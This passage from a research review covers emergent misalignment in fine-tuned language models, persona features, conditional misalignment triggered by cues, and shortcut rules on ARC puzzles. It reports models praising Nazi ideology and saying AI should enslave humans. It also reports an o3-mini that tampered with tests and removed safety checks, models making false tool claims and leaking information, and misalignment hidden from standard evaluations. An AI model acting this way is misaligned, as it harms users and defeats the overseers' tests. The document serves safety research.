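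The values fitted to each agent separately are more informative, because they don't depend on how the model simulates training. Fitting values for features alone reduces the loss from 0.368 to 0.125, which is 88% of the improvement from fitting a separate value for every object, so these agents' preferences depend mostly on the objects' individual features.

The remaining gap, from 0.125 to 0.092, is too large to be sampling noise. Each agent had 276 pairs with 100 episodes each, so if values were sums of parts, the 14 extra numbers per agent should lower the loss by only about 0.0003. Particular combinations therefore affect the agents' choices, but this need not be because the agents learned a concept of "red cross". Some combinations may be harder for the network to detect, or a second matching feature may add less than the first. Comparing the quantity above for each agent's own goal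 with the same quantity for combinations that were never a goal would help to separate these explanations, because a learned composite should stand out only for the goal.

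## Language models: concepts that predict how fine-tuning generalises

In the mazes, a list of the goals an agent had trained on predicted which new objects it would pursue. Developers of language models would like to make similar predictions about fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples to teach it a task. The examples cover only that task, but training on them changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks.

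### Insecure code and harmful advice

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, work first released in February 2025, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer consisted of code with a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazi ideology, giving illegal advice and saying that AI should enslave humans.

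They call this effect emergent misalignment. To measure it, they asked the model eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm and coherence, and they excluded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

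These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate for GPT-4o was only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) add in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that rates depend on the judge and thresholds, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

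A language model's raw attributes are its tokens, the words and parts of words in the text. They give little reason to expect this result, since the training answers are all code and the test questions contain none. Two control experiments show more clearly why tokens are the wrong level of description:

| Training answers | Code is insecure | User asked for insecure code | Broad misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
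| Insecure code | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Secure code | 0 | 0 | No |
| Insecure code, requested for a legitimate purpose | 1 | 1 | No |

The first and third sets contain the same answers, so the answers alone can't explain the difference. The composite concept "insecure AND NOT requested" does predict it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent behind an answer matters. Someone who secretly gives a user dangerous code is acting maliciously, and a malicious character would also give bad advice about marriage or money.

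This explanation predicts that harmful training data without code will have the same effect. Other researchers confirmed this by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

### A feature for a toxic persona

If fine-tuning makes a model speak as a malicious character, something in its activations should correspond to that character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for it at OpenAI. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect answers in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, and all of these datasets caused misalignment. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

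1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They ran 44 test questions through the original and the fine-tuned models and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen.
3. They took 1,000 features with large rises and steered the original model with each one, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token.
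4. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent, and then read the texts that activated these features most.

The strongest of the ten features is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that use role-play. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

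Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a satire feature did lead to factual errors. These differences support the features' names, because a general disturbance of the network would be unlikely to produce such specific effects.

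*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature to Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Subtracting a feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 lowered their rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

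In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the rise in the toxic persona feature's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. However, they had used some of the same models to find the feature, which makes this result weaker evidence. A better test used datasets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature was already clearly more active at 5%. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning, though a rise without any misbehaviour could also be a false alarm.

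### What a feature's name covers

Features are usually named after the texts that activate them most, and the name may not fit the texts that activate them more weakly. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that activates most strongly on texts about nuclear weapons and more weakly on texts about international conflict in general. Another feature activates most strongly on texts about the Space Shuttle but also responds to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, apparently because a shuttle had the same name.

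A feature's name can also cover cases where the feature is inactive. *DECODE* (2026) describes features that seem to follow a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, where a different feature is active instead. Someone who examines only the first feature can't see these exceptions.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) notes that even an accurate name for a feature doesn't show that the model uses it, and that a steering test is needed to show this. Vetter and colleagues tested about 30 features per model, chosen mostly because their labels suggested jailbreaks, deception or mockery. Only 20% caused misalignment when added. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict its effect either.

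The labels still helped narrow the search. In three of the models, steering with the chosen features produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average, compared with 0.2% or less for random features that had also shifted during fine-tuning.

The toxic persona feature passed the steering test, so it influences behaviour whether or not its name is accurate. Its use as a detector is less secure because it relies on the feature's average activation over ordinary questions, which is probably much weaker than its activation on the texts used to name it. A small rise in this average might therefore reflect something other than toxicity, such as a more fictional style.

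### Removing a concept during training

Steering changes a model after fine-tuning has already harmed it, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes during training. The researcher first chooses the directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept. While the model trains, the program removes the component of the activations along each direction, so later layers never receive it.

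Normally, strengthening a malicious persona helps the model predict insecure code, so training strengthens it. Removing the persona's direction takes away this benefit, so training has to fit the examples in some other way. Ideally, the model learns to write insecure code without changing how it answers other questions. The method resembles deleting the opponent's paddle from the Pong agent's inputs, except that it removes a direction in the activations. It also requires no new training data. Betley and colleagues report that suppressing such directions during fine-tuning can substantially reduce misalignment.

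Nadaf tested the same kind of operation on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters. To find the directions, Nadaf had the model process identical responses after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random directions would overlap by about 0.0008.

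| Change to the model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| The same, with as many random directions removed | No change |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added | Up to 45.4% |

This result is strong evidence that the model uses these directions when it becomes misaligned. It is less encouraging as a test of concept ablation, because the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the method would not help a developer who wants that behaviour. The model may have failed because the narrow task was itself a form of recklessness, so removing recklessness also prevented it from learning the task.

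*BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports a better compromise from a milder method, which discourages the strengthening of a small set of chosen features during training. Across six subjects, it reduced misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the task it was learning. However, misalignment returned when training continued for long enough, apparently because the model came to rely on other features or layers. The CoinRun network likewise had more than one way of detecting buzzsaws, so blocking the directions that researchers have found may leave others that the model can learn to use.

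### Models that look repaired

A small amount of further fine-tuning can reverse much of a model's emergent misalignment, but some misbehaviour may remain. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. But some kinds of misbehaviour in a broader test had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model fine-tuned on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on secure code.

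Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, asked whether such models are repaired or only behave well on the standard questions. They added cues that resembled the harmful training data. For models trained on insecure code, for example, they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

| Model and training | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with the cue |
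|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with benign chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The cue for the last model was a statement that the question was for a class. Its result complicates the original control experiment, in which such models had seemed unaffected. GPT-4o showed this effect at a rate of only 0.3%.

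The evidence is much stronger for mixing than for later benign training. The 0.41% rate is small, and most of it came from two of the eight questions. Wang and colleagues' repair used far fewer benign examples, so it may have been less complete, but they did not test it with such cues.

Models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still gave misaligned answers when the cue was present. At the same share, Wang and colleagues had found a rise in the toxic persona feature but no misalignment on their standard questions. This suggests that the feature's early warning may have reflected a real change that those questions missed, although the comparison is loose because the two studies mixed the code with different benign data.

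The models sometimes learned another composite concept. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison and the rest were harmless. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. The malicious behaviour had spread well beyond recipes, but only to subjects related to fish or the sea.

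In other cases, the cue works through its wording rather than its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that normally leads it to say it is Hitler, but included in the training examples an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the trained models claimed to be Hitler almost every time they were given that instruction, and rarely or never without it. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also produced the claim in a substantial share of answers. A developer who tested only instructions with the original meaning would miss this effect.

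### Predicting the spread before training

If misalignment depends on how closely a question resembles the training data, that resemblance should predict which questions bring it out. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) made such predictions using activations from before the harmful fine-tuning. They averaged the activations for the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking.

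That number is for groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, and for the best layer in each model, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate. Distance also failed to predict what happened when the researchers reworded a prompt or added a random token to it. A direction fitted to harm scores from other prompts did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict how aligned a model's answers would be, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

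Li and colleagues argue that their results count against the persona explanation for three main reasons. Rewriting training data as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. The directions for misalignment also differed between datasets. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Finally, when they instructed ordinary models to be evil, harm was not consistently greater for prompts near the training data.

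This is good evidence against a single evil persona that is equally active everywhere, but weaker evidence against one whose strength depends on the context. Support for the third argument also varies by model. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 when the model followed an instruction to be evil and −0.65 after harmful fine-tuning, so the test did not distinguish the two.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose a version of the persona explanation that allows for context. They suggest that a model has a default persona, which influences its answers everywhere, and local ones that particular instructions bring out. Training that changes the default should spread widely, and training that changes a local persona should stay local. They measure how narrowly a behaviour generalises as

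narrowness = rate under the training instruction − average rate under other instructions

Researchers fine-tuned 120 models, each to show one of four behaviours, such as flattering the user or mentioning goblins, under one of 15 instructions. Before training, they measured the distance between the average activations with each instruction and those with no instruction. The greater the distance, the more narrowly the behaviour tended to generalise, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

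Zhao and colleagues also tested whether changing the distance would change the narrowness. They first trained a model to respond to a "playful" instruction as it would with no instruction, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Flattery learned under that instruction then spread much further, and its narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percentage points. The measured distance is therefore useful in practice, but the evidence does not establish that it is a distance between personas. It may include any effect an instruction has on the activations, not just the character it suggests.

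A simpler prediction uses behaviour alone. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and tested them in others. The rates in the two subjects follow

Φ⁻¹(rate in new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28). The slope β shows how strongly the behaviour spreads. The researchers fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth. The median share of variation explained was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

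The slope for unsafe advice also depended on which layers were trained. Training only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 between medical and do-it-yourself advice, while training only the last three gave 0.37. If α is −0.5 in both cases and 90% of medical answers are unsafe, the formula predicts that 62% of do-it-yourself answers will be unsafe after training the first three layers and 49% after training the last three. Changing common settings such as the learning rate mostly moved models along the same line, so these changes reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by weakening what the model learned in the first place.

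### Models that act as agents

Most of these experiments test a model's answers to questions, but a model that works as an agent can also do harm through its actions. Wang and colleagues studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks through reinforcement learning, by tampering with the tests. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But in simulated tasks, it removed safety checks that got in the way of its objective more often than a version that had not learned to cheat. It was also more likely than that version to answer confidently when answering required tools it didn't have.

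GPT-4o behaved similarly after fine-tuning on examples of cheating, and its toxic persona feature became more active. Adding that feature to the original GPT-4o did not increase the false claims about tools, but adding features for descriptions of crimes and for characters who deceive others did. A monitor that tracked only the toxic persona feature could therefore miss some of the harmful behaviour that matters most in agents.

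Some of the harm may have little to do with malicious characters. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes versions of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on records of multi-step tool use. In a simulated scenario, the model trained on adversarial records leaked information significantly more often than the original, and filtering the data made little difference. A model trained on benign records leaked information 15.5% of the time, also more often than the original, so part of the increase could come from training on tool use itself. None of the models schemed in separate tests designed to elicit scheming.

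*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on benign agent data can make models carry out harmful tasks they should refuse. Adding a suitable prefix to the model's response restored the refusals. A linear probe gave low values when the agents complied with harmful tasks and higher values when the prefix made them refuse, but this doesn't show that the probe's direction caused the refusals.

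## Grid puzzles and unfamiliar games: right answers from the wrong concept

Fine-tuning trains a language model on thousands of examples, whereas each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, gives it only a few. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule, such as extending a line until it reaches the edge, turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver then receives a new grid and has to produce the matching second grid, with every cell correct.

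One correct grid is weak evidence that the solver found the intended concept, because another rule may give the same grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) therefore has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different", with three test grids per puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects that share a shape. In another, it must keep lines that run in the same direction, and in a third, it must copy both halves of a grid if they match but only the left half if they don't. A shortcut that solves one of these puzzles is unlikely to solve most of the ten.

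In 2023, people solved 83% to 97% of the test grids, depending on the concept, and GPT-4 solved 3% to 33%. The GPT-4 scores are now outdated, since later models have matched people's accuracy.

### One puzzle, two rules

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver sees a row of coloured cells and has to give the colour in the middle. Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit for each colour (1 for blue, 2 for red and so on). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different rule for this puzzle: find the digits that occur least often and, if there are several, take the second smallest. The rows below are invented:

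| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Example: 2 2 5 2 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Example: 1 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Test: 3 6 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Test: 8 3 6 | 3 | 6 |

Claude's rule fits both examples and gives the right answer for the first test row. Only the second test row separates it from the intended rule, much as the Hex boards separated agents that used a pattern from those that didn't. The rule also depends on the order of the digits, which is arbitrary, and a person looking at colours would have no such order to use.

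### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, collected rules like this one. They gave the 480 ConceptARC test grids to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, once as text and once as images, and asked for the rule and the output grid. They then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. They compared the results with answers from the people in the 2023 study, who had seen images.

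The table covers runs in which the models could also write and run Python code. The shares of intended rules for text are calculated from the published figures.

| Solver and input | Correct grid | Intended rule | Correct grids with another rule | Wrong grids with the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 57.3% | 27% | 9% |
| Gemini, text | 60.4% | 46.0% | 28% | 6% |
| Claude, text | 55.0% | 57.5% | 19% | 30% |
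| o3, images | 29.2% | 40.0% | 30% | 28% |
| Gemini, images | 5.8% | 23.5% | 21% | 20% |
| Claude, images | 6.9% | 14.4% | 39% | 11% |
| People, images | 73% | – | 7% | – |

With text input, o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it gave an unintended or wrong rule for 27% of its correct grids, compared with 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify 19% of people's rules for correct grids. It rises to 9% if those rules are left out, and would be 26% in the unlikely case that all of them were unintended or wrong.

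Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate a model's grasp of the concepts when the input is text and understate it when the input is an image. The claim about text holds for o3 and Gemini but not for Claude, which gave the intended rule slightly more often than the correct grid. This is partly because the researchers counted a correct grid in the wrong format as an error. Claude's accuracy rises to 59.2% if other formats are allowed.

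All three models often misread the picture, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong, and then applied a good rule to the wrong cells. Such visual errors affected 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could then use image-processing software.

Unintended rules also lowered the models' scores. With text, o3's grid was correct in 96% of the cases where it gave the intended rule and in 55% of those where it gave an unintended one. For Gemini, the figures were 95% and 54%. Many of the failures were presumably on test grids where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, like the row 8 3 6.

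It is not always obvious which rules count as unintended. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini proposed turning a magenta cell black if it touches a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. A programmer might well define "outside" in a similar way. But the rule would fail on a solid magenta block, whose middle cells touch no black, and that is a reason to class it as a shortcut. When four people classified the same 192 rules independently, pairs agreed on 85% of them on average.

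### Does a stated rule show what the model computed?

Researchers can't see most of the reasoning a model does before it writes its rule, so the rule could be a plausible explanation for an answer the model reached another way. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule matched the model's grid. When the puzzles were given as text, the two matched in 98% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, which they take as evidence that the rules reflect the models' reasoning.

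The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because a match doesn't show which rule the model used when several rules lead to the same grid. In the example, both rules give 6 for the row 3 6 8. Wrong grids that follow from an unintended rule are more informative, since a model using the intended rule would be unlikely to produce them.

A stated rule may also describe only one attempt. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, its rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases.

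Changing the input tests a model without relying on its own account. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves every puzzle's intended rule unchanged. On ARC's public evaluation puzzles, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits and may have been using numerical shortcuts. But rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the familiar format and change only the numerical order.

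Another approach is to ask a model to write the rule as a program, which a computer can run on many new grids. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) did this with five models from early 2026 on 400 public ARC puzzles. In separate conversations, it also asked them to judge whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first. The models produced the correct grid 63% to 89% of the time, but passed all five tests, including the program, on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. Some of the drop is expected because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time.

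The researchers then looked at cases where a model's program was correct on the puzzle's own grids but another of its answers was wrong. The program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time, and they conclude that models often give answers that contradict a rule they have stated correctly. But a program that is right on every grid must disagree with every wrong answer, so the low agreement is largely a result of how they selected the cases. The figure does show that most of the errors did not come from a model consistently applying one slightly wrong rule.

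Each request also started a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its earlier program and may have inferred a different rule. In two identical runs, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 and 188 puzzles, but only 146 puzzles were in both sets.

### More puzzles, and a look at the activations

Three test grids per puzzle may not be enough to expose a shortcut. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generated 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle. They tested open-weight models, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Some of this gap may come from occasional mistakes, since a model that has the right rule but gets one grid in 20 wrong would solve all ten only about 60% of the time.

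Because the model's weights are public, the researchers could also examine its activations just after it had read a puzzle's examples. They took a puzzle, a second with the same label and a third with a different label, and measured how often the first puzzle's activations were closer to the second's than to the third's (50% by chance). At the layer with the clearest grouping, this happened 73.4% of the time when the labels were operations, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, and 64.5% when they were ConceptARC concepts, such as "inside" or "above". The activations therefore group puzzles more by what the solver has to do than by concept.

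The model may still have the concept "inside", because a concept can lie along a single direction that a probe could detect but that hardly affects the overall distance between two puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues also acknowledge they have not shown that the model relies on the groups they found. They suggest shifting a puzzle's activations towards another group to see whether the model then applies that group's operation.

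### Games without instructions

The strongest models now solve 98.5% of the original kind of puzzle, according to the results table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. Its newest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the actions do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned so far. Most of the games are private and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones.

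The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a typical successful human tester finishes a level in h actions and the agent in a, the agent's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Two months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games and found successes based on the wrong concept. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character, which worked because the level was forgiving. The second level required the real mechanic, which involved matching shapes and pushing, but the model kept using a version of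 its wrong theory and never recovered. The models also mistook new games for ones they knew, including Sokoban and CoinRun, and wasted actions on rules that didn't apply.

Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other uses the developer's own tools for managing context, which can preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the developer's own tools, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By late November, ARC Prize's results table listed 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The table doesn't name the setup, but it probably shows results with the developers' own tools, because its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95%, close to the 99.9% reported in September.

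GPT-6 Astra's lower score is another case of a score understating what a model can do. The model has the same weights in both setups, so the lower score can't mean it was unable to work out the games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

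These results are strong evidence of generalisation. With the developer's tools, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, which rules out blind trial and error. A wrong theory like Opus 4.7's is also much less likely to work for a whole game than for a single grid, because later levels use the same mechanic in new ways. Unlike the Atari agents that failed when a game became simpler, these models can handle rules they have to discover themselves.

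It is less clear how far the models had to generalise. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train on large numbers of similar games, and reports a sign that something similar happened with the earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's standard code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Keeping the test games private prevents models from memorising solutions, but it doesn't prevent developers from training them on similar games. ARC Prize also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

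The scores also don't show which concepts the models used. Two theories of a game can make the same predictions on all of its levels, just as the two rules gave the same result for the row 3 6 8. GPT-6 Astra's notes give some clues, because the model recorded the game's objects, rules and plans there in its own compact code. For one game, the notes list which point on the screen rotates a part and which points lengthen or shorten other parts.

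Like the rules that Beger and colleagues collected, the notes are the model's own account, but researchers could test this one by changing it. In the standard setup, the model relies on its notes to carry what it has learned from one move to the next. If researchers swapped the points listed for rotating and lengthening, a model that uses the notes should click the wrong point. ARC Prize's analysis describes the notes but doesn't include such an experiment.
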